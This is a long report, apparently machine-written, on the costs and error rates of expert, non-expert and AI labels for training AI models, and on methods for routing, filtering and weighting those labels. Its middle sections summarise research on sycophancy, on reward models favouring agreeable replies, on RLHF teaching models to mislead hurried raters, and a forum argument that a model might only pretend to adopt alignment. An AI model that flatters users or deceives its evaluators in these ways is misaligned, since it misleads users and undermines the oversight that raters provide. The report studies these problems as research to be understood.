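| General knowledge, OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
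| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Training on filtered labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones in most cases. The last row is an exception, with a gap of 13 points. The Llama row is the best evidence for filtering in mathematics, because Qwen models sometimes improve even when trained on wrong answers. Unfiltered labels made the Llama model worse, while filtered ones raised its accuracy by more than 5 points.

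In one of the chess rows, filtered labels beat correct ones. The filter changes which puzzles the student is trained on as well as how accurate the labels are. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the labeller's moves with the official answers, the Qwen student's accuracy barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the advantage over ordinary correct labels therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favours easier puzzles, but easier puzzles alone did not help this student. A random selection with the same mix of difficulty and unfiltered labels gave 35.9%.

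The filter must itself be trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how often it scores a right label above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On chess puzzles, this was 76% after training on 100 items, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. In the running example, 1,000 expert labels would cost $25,000, more than twice the whole budget. But the correct labels can come from another dataset with the same format. A filter trained on MMLU averaged 92% on other multiple-choice tests. One trained on chess got 56% on multiple-choice questions, hardly better than guessing.

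Strict filtering is also wasteful. In one test, holding the noise rate below 10% meant keeping only 16% of the labels, or paying for about six labels for each one kept. That is acceptable for AI labels, which cost a fraction of a cent each. The method also requires the developer to record the labeler's internal state, which isn't possible with human raters or with AI models whose owners don't give access to that state.

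### When the labeller's training data was skewed

A cheap AI labeller may have learned from data in which some cases are rare. In photographs of birds, for example, most waterbirds are on water and most land birds on land, so a model can identify most birds from the background but fail on the exceptions. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what a stronger student model learns from such a labeller.

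Their theory depends on the share of exceptions in the labeller's training data and the share in the new items it labels. If the shares are equal, the student always outperforms the labeller, given enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, and it can vanish even with unlimited cheap labels. In one of their cases, exceptions make up 40% of the labeller's training data and 10% of the new items. The student then does worse than the labeller if the two kinds of item are different enough.

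Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets. Adding exceptions to the items for labelling helped the student when the labeller had learned from balanced data, but made the student worse when the labeller had learned from skewed data, presumably because the labeller got those exceptions wrong. Such exceptions would be better suited to expert labels than to cheap ones.

Liu and colleagues repaired some of the damage without expert labels by retraining the student on the items it was most confident about, using a smaller penalty where it strongly contradicted the label. This improved results in 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. But they trained only the last layer of image models, so the size of the effect for language models is unknown. And when the labeller had learned from skewed data, the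 confident items included fewer of the exceptions, so the method worked partly by discarding the cases where the labeller most needed correcting.

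## Which judgments can non-experts not supply at any volume?

Cheap labels can improve a mix with expert labels only if they are right more often than wrong, and on some items they aren't. A non-expert may lack the knowledge to judge an answer, or may miss an error because they like the answer's style. Training can also reward the model for making the mistakes its raters miss. These problems need different remedies, because extra time can help a hurried rater, but half an hour isn't enough to learn a subject such as quantum mechanics.

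### Questions that a web search won't answer

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions meant to be too hard for anyone outside the relevant field. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options. Highly skilled non-experts tried to answer them with unrestricted web access, spending over 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts who had not written the questions scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves.

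How much pooling non-experts' answers could improve on their 34% accuracy depends on why they score nine points above chance. Suppose every non-expert had a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other three options. The most popular answer among about 30 of them would then be right as often as one expert. The expert would still be the better buy, because 30 people working half an hour each at $16 an hour cost $240, which pays for over two hours of an expert's time at $110 an hour.

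But a person who finds the answer to 12% of the questions and guesses on the rest also scores 34%. If everyone finds the same 12%, a vote among a thousand people does no better than one person, because all the votes on the other questions are guesses. It could do worse if most people pick a wrong option that looks right to outsiders. The average scores don't show which description is more accurate, but someone writing questions that a search can't answer is trying to make all outsiders guess.

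AI models no longer have this problem with GPQA. The usual test is its Diamond subset of 198 questions, which the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* has stopped testing new models because the scores are so high. (Artificial Analysis quotes the human scores of 65% and 34% for Diamond, but they belong to the full set. The rule for choosing Diamond questions largely determines how people score on them.)

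On the Vals AI list, Gemini 3.8 Flash answers 94% of the questions correctly for about 3 cents each. A developer who needs labels for exam-style science questions should therefore try an AI model before paying experts or non-experts. The questions have been public for three years, so some of the models may have seen the answers. A new set of expert-written questions would be a better check.

### Confident answers

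Raters can also miss errors they could have looked up. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some outputs sound authoritative and others cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and Hosking and colleagues marked 300 themselves as a more careful standard. The share of outputs marked as containing factual errors, excluding refusals, was as follows.

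| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three styles in the reverse order. By these figures, it caught more than half the errors in cautious answers but only about one in eleven in assertive ones. The careful standard is based on roughly 60 answers per style, so chance may explain some of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, but not how few errors the crowd found in the assertive answers.

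Lack of time probably explains part of the problem. Workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. A developer could test how much haste matters by paying the same workers to spend ten minutes on each item in a sample, which would cost far less than replacing them with experts.

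A single overall score hides the problem even more. When other crowd workers rated the answers from 1 to 5, their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. In a separate experiment, refusing a request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Asking raters to look for specific errors helps, but as the table shows, tone affects those judgments too. Workers even marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, apparently because an answer that seems bad in one way seems bad in others.

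### Agreeable answers

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Researchers call this fault sycophancy when a model learns it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the earlier calculation a shift of five points was enough for experts to overtake non-experts at a budget of $1,875.

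Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. Five crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The workers had no web access and were not themselves the users who held the misconceptions. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception sounded more plausible. The test was hard because each agreeable reply was the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) had scored highest out of 4,096.

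The reward model used to train Claude 2, itself trained partly on human comparisons, made similar mistakes. It preferred the agreeable reply to a bare correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, to an explained correction 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then asked a model for 4,096 agreeable replies to each misconception and had different judges choose the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth still chose a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because the model had sometimes written nothing better. The Claude 2 reward model chose one about 75% of the time.

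One remedy Sharma and colleagues suggest is pooling the preferences of more people. As with any shared mistake, pooling works only if most raters recognize the misconception.

More recent work suggests that the effect in the labels themselves is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzed three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that ties were common. The largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement. The same paper describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which users preferred and trusted flattering advice about their personal relationships. A developer who collects ratings from users should therefore expect more of this bias than one who hires outsiders.

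Models still tend to agree with users too much. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. The models were more critical when they evaluated a post independently than when they replied to its writer. This shows that the problem has persisted through several generations of models, but not that human labels caused it.

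### When training finds what raters miss

RLHF can raise raters' noise rate even if they work just as carefully. Suppose non-experts approve 30% of a chatbot's clumsy wrong answers and 80% of its persuasive ones. If one wrong answer in ten is persuasive, they approve 35% of wrong answers. RLHF makes highly rated answers more common, including the persuasive wrong ones. If all the wrong answers end up persuasive, the same raters will approve 80% of them.

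Random mistakes don't cause this, because they don't depend on what the answer says and so give the model nothing to learn. A noise rate measured before training would also mislead the developer in the example. Expert checks are more informative on the latest model's answers than on the ones the reward model learned from.

How often this happens in ordinary training is uncertain. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training raised hurried raters' approval but barely raised correctness. A re-examination of their code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The model had to answer questions about long stories, but the training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was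 not given the stories. With full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The re-examination covered only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the tests with human raters. It also acknowledges that the incentive to mislead is real and has caused trouble in products trained on users' feedback. Together, the two studies suggest that a model that can win approval by being right will mostly do so. If so, the danger is greatest when the model can't find the right answer or when the judge can't recognise it, as with non-experts judging questions like GPQA's.

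### Do rater errors get worse as models improve?

The forum post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* argues that these errors are more worrying than careless ones because they give the model a specific incentive to deceive its evaluators. They also grow with the model's ability, so more powerful models would be less aligned. The post says careless mistakes could still be disastrous. To prevent them, developers can examine every label closely if they need little data, but have to delegate the work and control its quality if they need a lot. As an example of delegation, one commenter cites Google, which has thousands of raters judge search results using a 200-page handbook.

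The post gives arguments for and against needing a lot of data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and accuracy may matter only in the last few rounds of training. A model that already understands what people want may need very little data to learn to pursue it. But reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master a simple video game, and harder tasks may need more detailed guidance. In the comments, the post's writer estimates that RLHF at the time used thousands of hours of human feedback, and expects developers to be able to afford over 100 times as much. At $110 an hour, 100,000 hours of expert time would cost $11 million before vendor fees.

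Several commenters think the post expects too much of data. One objects that perfect labels might solve the problem in theory, but a real solution has to work with the labels people can get, so developers should choose the data and the training method together. Another points out that many models can fit the same labels equally well, and some will behave badly on new tasks. A third worries that a model able to understand the instruction to be aligned may already have other goals, and may only pretend to adopt the new one. These objections apply to expert labels too, and none of the three commenters disputes that non-experts fall further behind as models improve.

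There is some evidence that mistakes become harder for raters to catch as models improve. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models' outputs were harder to critique. But better models also make fewer mistakes. If a chatbot is wrong on 40% of questions and raters approve 35% of its wrong answers, they approve a wrong answer on 14% of questions. If its successor is wrong on 10% and raters approve 80% of those answers, they approve a wrong answer on only 8% of questions, even though their labels on wrong answers are now less accurate than coin flips. Whether more mistakes get through as models improve depends on whether raters' approval of wrong answers rises faster than the error rate falls, which probably differs by subject.

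### Helping the non-expert instead of hiring the expert

The main reply to the argument is scalable oversight, in which AI helps the rater as well as writing the answers. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, so the help can improve along with the model that needs checking. But the results suggested that even large models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

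Critiques can also help people with some skill. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critics on finding mistakes that language models had made in code. Reviewers preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", mostly in non-coding tasks. However, they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

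In a debate, two people or AI models who know the material argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who doesn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered hard questions about a text more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single adviser, who argued for the right answer only half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives reasons why a single adviser is less useful. The judge hears no arguments for the other answer, so can't compare the two sides, and the adviser can learn to exploit the judge because no opponent is there to expose its tricks. Training the models to win debates made judges slightly more accurate.

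Debate doesn't bring non-experts up to expert accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges judged 70.1% of disputed factual claims correctly, and an ordinary GPT-4o judge 69.8%. AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people did better than the human judges. A developer who already has the debate could have used those AI judges instead of paying people.

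*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about these gains. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Real models are right much more often, so the natural comparison is with people who question a strong model freely. Across two studies with human judges, the assisted groups did no better overall than those people. The researchers knew of no publicly reported test with human judges in which any such method had beaten free consultation with a modern leading model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds no documented case of a leading lab using these methods in production.

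People who improve on a mediocre AI's verdicts can make a good AI's verdicts less accurate. Suppose people who see an AI's verdict fix 40% of its mistakes but overturn one in 15 of its correct verdicts. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they raise accuracy to 80%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they lower accuracy to just under 91%, because it makes so few mistakes that the correct verdicts they overturn outnumber the mistakes they fix.

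### What an assisted label costs

Labels from non-experts working with an AI assistant are a third option, with their own price and error rate. Comparing the options by price per correct label is misleading, because a coin toss costing $1 would supply correct labels at $2 each. A better measure is the price divided by (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, which gives the cost of as much information as one perfect label contains. Suppose non-experts are wrong 45% of the time on hard items, and that working with an AI assistant triples the price of a label and cuts their error rate to 20%.

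| Label | Price | Noise rate | Cost of one perfect label's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | $1.00 | 45% | $100.00 |
| Non-expert with AI assistant | $3.00 | 20% | $8.33 |
| Expert | $25.00 | 5% | $30.86 |
| AI alone | $0.03 | 25% | $0.12 |

These noise rates are invented, but they show how little the assistant has to improve accuracy. At $3 per label, assisted non-experts are better value than experts if they err less than 34% of the time. On easier items, where unassisted non-experts err 30% of the time, their labels provide the equivalent of one perfect label for $6.25. Paying for the same assistant on those items, with the same 20% error rate, would waste money.

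The figure that favors the AI alone assumes that its errors are independent. Buying more labels at 3 cents each won't correct a mistake that the AI makes every time. Adding a person is worth the extra $2.97 per label only if they catch these mistakes. A developer can check this by having experts label a few hundred items and comparing both the assisted labels and the AI's own with the experts' labels.

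Assistance can also make non-experts' errors less independent. If five people read the same persuasive but wrong critique, they may all change their minds, and their agreement then adds little evidence beyond the critique itself. Hosking and colleagues mention a study by Si and colleagues in which people relied too much on convincing but incorrect AI explanations. Giving raters different assistants might help, but AI models also share many mistakes.

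### Where experts fall short

Experts can also be less accurate than the model they are judging. Suppose that on questions like GPQA's, an expert is right 74% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is then right and the expert wrong on about 25% of questions, and the reverse is true on about 4%. Replacing the model's answers with the expert's would introduce nearly seven errors for each one it fixed. The comparison is a little unfair to the expert, who would probably do better after reading the model's reasoning, and the two scores come from different selections of questions.

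Other results support the same conclusion but have weaknesses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues, and the company selling the system ran the study. On GDPval's professional tasks, the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human experts in just under half of the comparisons.

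Experts are still useful for checking whether the test itself is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists regrade models' answers to leading benchmarks. The regrading revealed broken evaluations, and once those were corrected, the models scored close to the maximum. But expertise isn't always an advantage in checking questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), ten researchers, mostly graduate-level, and several AI judges applied the same criteria to a set of questions, and the AI judges were better at removing the bad ones.

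Some judgments are beyond both experts and models for now. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If AI agents do that research, it could contain errors that no reviewer notices, even if the agents intend no harm. Predicting whether a proposed experiment will work poses a similar problem. An expert can give an opinion today for $25 or $250, but a developer can't learn how noisy that opinion is until somebody runs the experiment.

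## How can a few expert labels guide many cheap ones?

Experts can make cheap labels more useful without doing much of the labelling. AI models can use expert labels as examples, or a developer can save the experts for items that a cheap rater probably got wrong. The developer can also estimate during training how far to trust each rater, and experts can write grading rules for others to apply. Published tests of these methods report large savings or better models, but none of the methods deals well with cheap raters' confident mistakes.

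### Verified examples for AI labellers

Public preference datasets contain tens of millions of comparisons, many with AI labels that nobody has checked. At the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million of them from more than 40 sources and used a small human-checked set to clean up the rest. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

1. People check some comparisons, helped by AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs.
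2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled comparisons and takes a test on the human-checked ones.
3. A search finds unchecked comparisons similar to the checked ones, and it finds more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several AI models label what the search found, with similar human-checked comparisons in the prompt as examples, and pool their answers.

The new labels join the training data for the next round. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

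In step 3, the number of similar comparisons the search retrieves depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people judged better. The search retrieves eight if p is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p is higher. Suppose the checked set includes the warfarin question. If the reward model gives the answer with the bleeding warning a 35% chance of winning, the search retrieves eight comparisons, probably about other drug combinations. At 55% it retrieves four, and at 90% it retrieves one.

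This method produces many new comparisons from a few expert labels. If a developer has 400 expert labels and the reward model gets 100 wrong, those 100 lead to 800 new comparisons. If the other 300 lead to two each, the total is 1,400 before removing duplicates. Even with ten AI judgments per comparison at a cent each, labelling them all costs $140, while the expert labels cost $10,000.

After the eight rounds, Liu and colleagues cleaned the remaining tens of millions of comparisons automatically. If the reward model agreed with a comparison's original label, they kept the label without another check. If it disagreed, AI models judged the comparison, again with human-checked examples to refer to. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. It kept an original label if the second model agreed with it and so did either the AI judges or the first reward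 model.

The process kept 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6%, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong.

### What the human checks contributed

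In an early version of the project, a model trained with 12 million extra uncleaned comparisons did no better than the model trained on the starting dataset. A model trained on about 290,000 cleaned comparisons beat the best earlier open model.

Liu and colleagues could test the separate steps only in the first round, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering by AI models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing those models human-checked examples added about 0.9 points, and human filtering gained 2.3 points over the starting model. In another test, they varied what the annotators had to work with:

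| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, with AI-written notes and criteria | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

Each group of labels covered different items, and the three sets of items already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain may also be due to chance. Unaided people were barely more useful than AI models, and most of the benefit came from the notes and tools.

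Liu and colleagues do not describe their annotators as experts in the subjects of the items. The annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. Their study is therefore good evidence for careful checking, but not for paying $25 a label. Non-experts with these tools might do the same work for less, except on questions that a search doesn't answer, like GPQA's.

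The method can miss mistakes on whole topics because each search starts from a checked item. If the checked set contains nothing about drug interactions, no search will start from that topic. The automatic stage can also miss mistakes, because a wrong label passes the first filter whenever the reward model makes the same mistake.

### Sending doubtful items to an expert

Routing means deciding for each item whether a cheap or an expert rater should label it. Developers often route by rule of thumb, without knowing how many errors will remain. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit.

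Their system has a fast AI model, a slower one that reasons at length, and an expert. An item's uncertainty score is 1 minus the average probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment in its answer. Items scoring below a first threshold keep the fast model's label, those between the first and second thresholds go to the slow model, and the rest go to the expert.

To set the thresholds, the developer buys expert labels for a random calibration sample and works out the error rate r that each pair of thresholds would have produced on it. Since r could be low by luck, the method adds a margin. If the expert labels all m items in the sample, the upper limit on the true error rate is

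r + 1.645 × √(r(1 − r)/m).

The developer then picks the pair of thresholds with the lowest labeling cost among those whose upper limit on the error rate is within the tolerance. In at least 95% of calibration samples, the error rate on new items will be within the tolerance.

The margin can be expensive. For a tolerance of 5%, the formula requires the following samples:

| Error rate in the sample | Expert labels needed | Cost at $25 each |
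|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | $1,475 |
| 3% | 197 | $4,925 |
| 4% | 1,040 | $26,000 |

The first row is optimistic because the formula is unreliable when the sample contains only one or two errors. With 400 expert labels, a developer could certify thresholds that gave an error rate of up to 3.5%, but would spend the entire $10,000 on those labels and have nothing left to send new items to an expert.

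Zeng and colleagues' method had an average error rate of 4.0% on MATH-500, with a tolerance of 5%, and cost 78.5% less than using the expert for everything. Two small Qwen models were the cheap raters and the benchmark's answers were the "expert" labels, so no people took part. Each expert label was priced as if it took 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments) to write, the longest answer the models could give.

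The saving would be at least as large if experts were priced realistically. The routed labels cost 21.5% of the expert-only total, so at most 21.5% of the problems went to the expert. If AI labels cost almost nothing by comparison, the saving is at least 78.5%. But Zeng and colleagues' figure excludes the calibration labels, which could cost a small project more than routing saves. The saving varied by task, from 46% on logic puzzles to 86% on programming.

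The choice of uncertainty score also matters. When the score instead came from confidence statements in the models' output, routing logic puzzles between the slow model and the expert cost 22% more than using the expert alone.

### What the error guarantee covers

Zeng and colleagues call their guarantee distribution-free because it holds for any kind of data, but new items must come from the same source as the calibration sample. If RLHF changes how the chatbot answers, the developer has to calibrate again.

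The guarantee also treats every expert label as correct, so it limits disagreement with the expert rather than the true error rate. If the final labels differ from the expert's on 5% of items, and the expert is wrong on 5%, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

Finally, the limit applies to the average over all items. Suppose 2% of items are warfarin questions and the AI model is confidently wrong on all of them. The system can still meet its 5% limit, even though the expert never sees those questions. If confident mistakes affected 10% of items, the calibration sample would probably reveal the problem. But the thresholds select items only by uncertainty, so the developer would have to send many confident items to the expert to find the wrong ones. That would eliminate most of the saving.

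### A second model that looks for errors

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second AI model, rather than the labeller's own uncertainty, to choose which labels people review. The first model labels every item, the second (the critic) estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people check those with the highest estimates. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on the resulting labels, with GPT-4o as both labeller and critic.

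| Task | Human labels | AI labels | AI labels, human review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 88.7 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 12% |
| Photographs of clothing | 93.0 | 82.9 | 89.2 | 22% |
| Car models | 87.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 10% |
| Emotion in tweets | 81.8 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 18% |
| Irony in tweets | 70.2 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 34% |
| Questions about medical scans | 67.8 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 30% |

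On five of the six tasks, reviewing a third of the labels or fewer brought accuracy to within two points of all-human labelling. Lin and colleagues set the share of labels to review equal to the AI model's true error rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

The critic usually worked better when it was a different model from the labeller. Lin and colleagues suggest testing several models on a small human-labelled set, then using the best one to label and the second-best to criticise.

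They also tested a way to correct for errors that reviewers never see. If an item had a 10% chance of review and a reviewer corrected it, the correction counts ten times in training, to represent similar items that nobody reviewed. On average, this gives the same training objective as all-human labels. But some items had a tiny chance of review, so their corrections got enormous weights. On the car photographs, the resulting model was right only 11.5% of the time.

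The results in the table come from a simpler rule, which selects every item above a threshold of suspicion for review and none below it. This avoids the very large weights, but the correction is unbiased only if every item has some chance of review. Mistakes that the critic rates below the threshold stay in the training data.

### Which rater should get which item?

Ford has technicians sort warranty claims into categories, and some are better at it than others. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, worked out how to divide items among such raters when each can label only a limited number. They assume that an item's error rate rises with the model's uncertainty about it and falls with the rater's accuracy. Under these assumptions, giving the most accurate raters the items the model is least certain about minimizes the highest error rate on any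 item.

Suppose a weak rater has an uncertain item and a strong rater has an easier one. Of the four possible pairings of rater and item, the weak rater with the uncertain item has the highest error rate. Swapping the items removes that pairing, so the worst error rate can't rise.

Ahadi and colleagues report that, in most settings, their method was the most accurate of those they compared or close to it. But for most of the public datasets, they simulated the raters' errors using formulas that satisfy their method's assumptions.

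Minimising the worst error rate can also waste an expert's label. Suppose an expert would be wrong 45% of the time on an ambiguous item and 5% on an ordinary one, while a non-expert would be wrong 50% and 30% of the time. The rule assigns the ambiguous item to the expert, and by the square law the two labels are together worth 0.17 perfect ones. Swapping the assignments would raise that to 0.81. Ahadi and colleagues' full method can avoid this problem by leaving out items with an expected error rate above a set limit.

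A developer who routes items should also keep some expert money in reserve, because it is hard to predict how many will need an expert. In Zeng and colleagues' programming test, the average cost was 13.5% of the expert-only price, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across repeats. A budget equal to the average would have run out in about half the repeats. Budgeting for two standard deviations above the average means setting aside 24%, nearly twice as much. The benchmark is small, so costs would probably vary less in a large project.

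### Learning which raters to trust

Khetan and colleagues judged raters by comparing their labels with the predictions of the model in training, alternating between the two tasks. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do both at once. The inputs are items, labels and a record of who gave each label. Each rater i has a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1. If there are K options and the model gives a probability p to the option the rater chose, the method treats the probability of that label as

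βᵢp + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

A share βᵢ of rater i's labels follow the model's prediction of the right answer, and the rest are guesses. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities βᵢ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

With two options, β equals 1 − 2η, and the penalty becomes the one Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed for noisy preferences. However, REALM learns a separate noise rate for each rater instead of using one limit for everyone.

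On one set of science questions with four options, the method learned a reliability of 0.84 for a good rater and 0.02 for each of two poor ones. Suppose the model gives an option a 5% chance of being right. A label choosing that option changes the model about half as much as in ordinary training if it comes from the good rater, and 0.4% as much as in ordinary training if it comes from a poor one.

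In that test, the three simulated raters were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. Each labelled a third of the items, so only 37% of the labels were right. The table shows percent accuracy for the largest model tested (780 million parameters).

| Task | Options | Correct labels | Noisy labels, ordinary training | Noisy labels, REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 4 | 64.8 | 53.7 | 57.6 |
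| OpenBookQA (science) | 4 | 71.6 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2 | 77.8 | 26.3 | 76.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 3 | 71.3 | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 5 | 67.8 | 50.4 | 60.4 |

The average gain was 17 points, or 9 without PIQA.

PIQA is the case most relevant to preference comparisons because its questions also have two options. The poor raters were right 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". A model trained the ordinary way learned the wrong answers, while one trained with REALM nearly matched a model trained on correct labels.

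The labels alone can't explain this success. They better fit the opposite explanation, in which two raters are right 90% of the time and the third is usually wrong. The model probably favoured the good rater because of its prior knowledge of the subject. But when Ghiasvand and colleagues increased the number of poor raters from two to nine, a smaller model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 65.2% to 43.6%, worse than guessing.

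The result also depended on how fast the reliabilities could change during training. The smaller model scored about 40% on PIQA at slower settings and about 66% at faster ones. REALM needs no expert labels in principle, but a developer would need some correct labels to choose this setting.

On real crowd labels, the gains were smaller. With one label per comment, REALM identified personal attacks on Wikipedia with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. When several workers had labelled each item, it beat Dawid and Skene's method by 0.7 to 3.4 points on three datasets. These tests probably overstate REALM's advantage, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the best and worst workers. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

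A single reliability score can't describe a rater who is good in general but wrong about warfarin. REALM also has a version that scores each rater separately on each task, which would help if the developer treated drug interactions as their own task and at least some raters understood them.

### Buying rules instead of labels

Experts can also write down what a good answer needs, as Dzieza's professionals do, and leave the grading to others. A pharmacist might write this rubric for the warfarin question:

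| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | +5 |
| Advises against taking ibuprofen without medical advice | +3 |
| Refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor | +2 |
| Claims that food makes the combination safe | −8 |

A non-expert or an AI model then checks every answer against the four criteria, and a program adds up the points. The total can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

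A rubric that takes half an hour at $110 an hour costs about $96 after the earlier allowances for review and vendor margin, as much as four expert labels. AI judgments cost at most 0.4 cents each at the prices quoted earlier, so grading another answer costs under 2 cents. This makes a rubric cheap per answer if the model will write hundreds of answers to the same question. But if every question needs its own rubric, $10,000 covers only about 100 questions.

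Written criteria helped the annotators in Liu and colleagues' project. The project's results on RewardBench 2, a 2025 test of reward models, can also be compared with those of LMUnit, which scores answers against written criteria. The scores below are percentages.

| Type of judgment | LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 87.2 | 84.6 |
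| Following precise instructions | 54.4 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| Several equally good answers | 90.1 | 81.2 |
| Average of all six categories | 82.1 | 84.1 |

Neither approach is better at everything. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show how much the criteria contributed.

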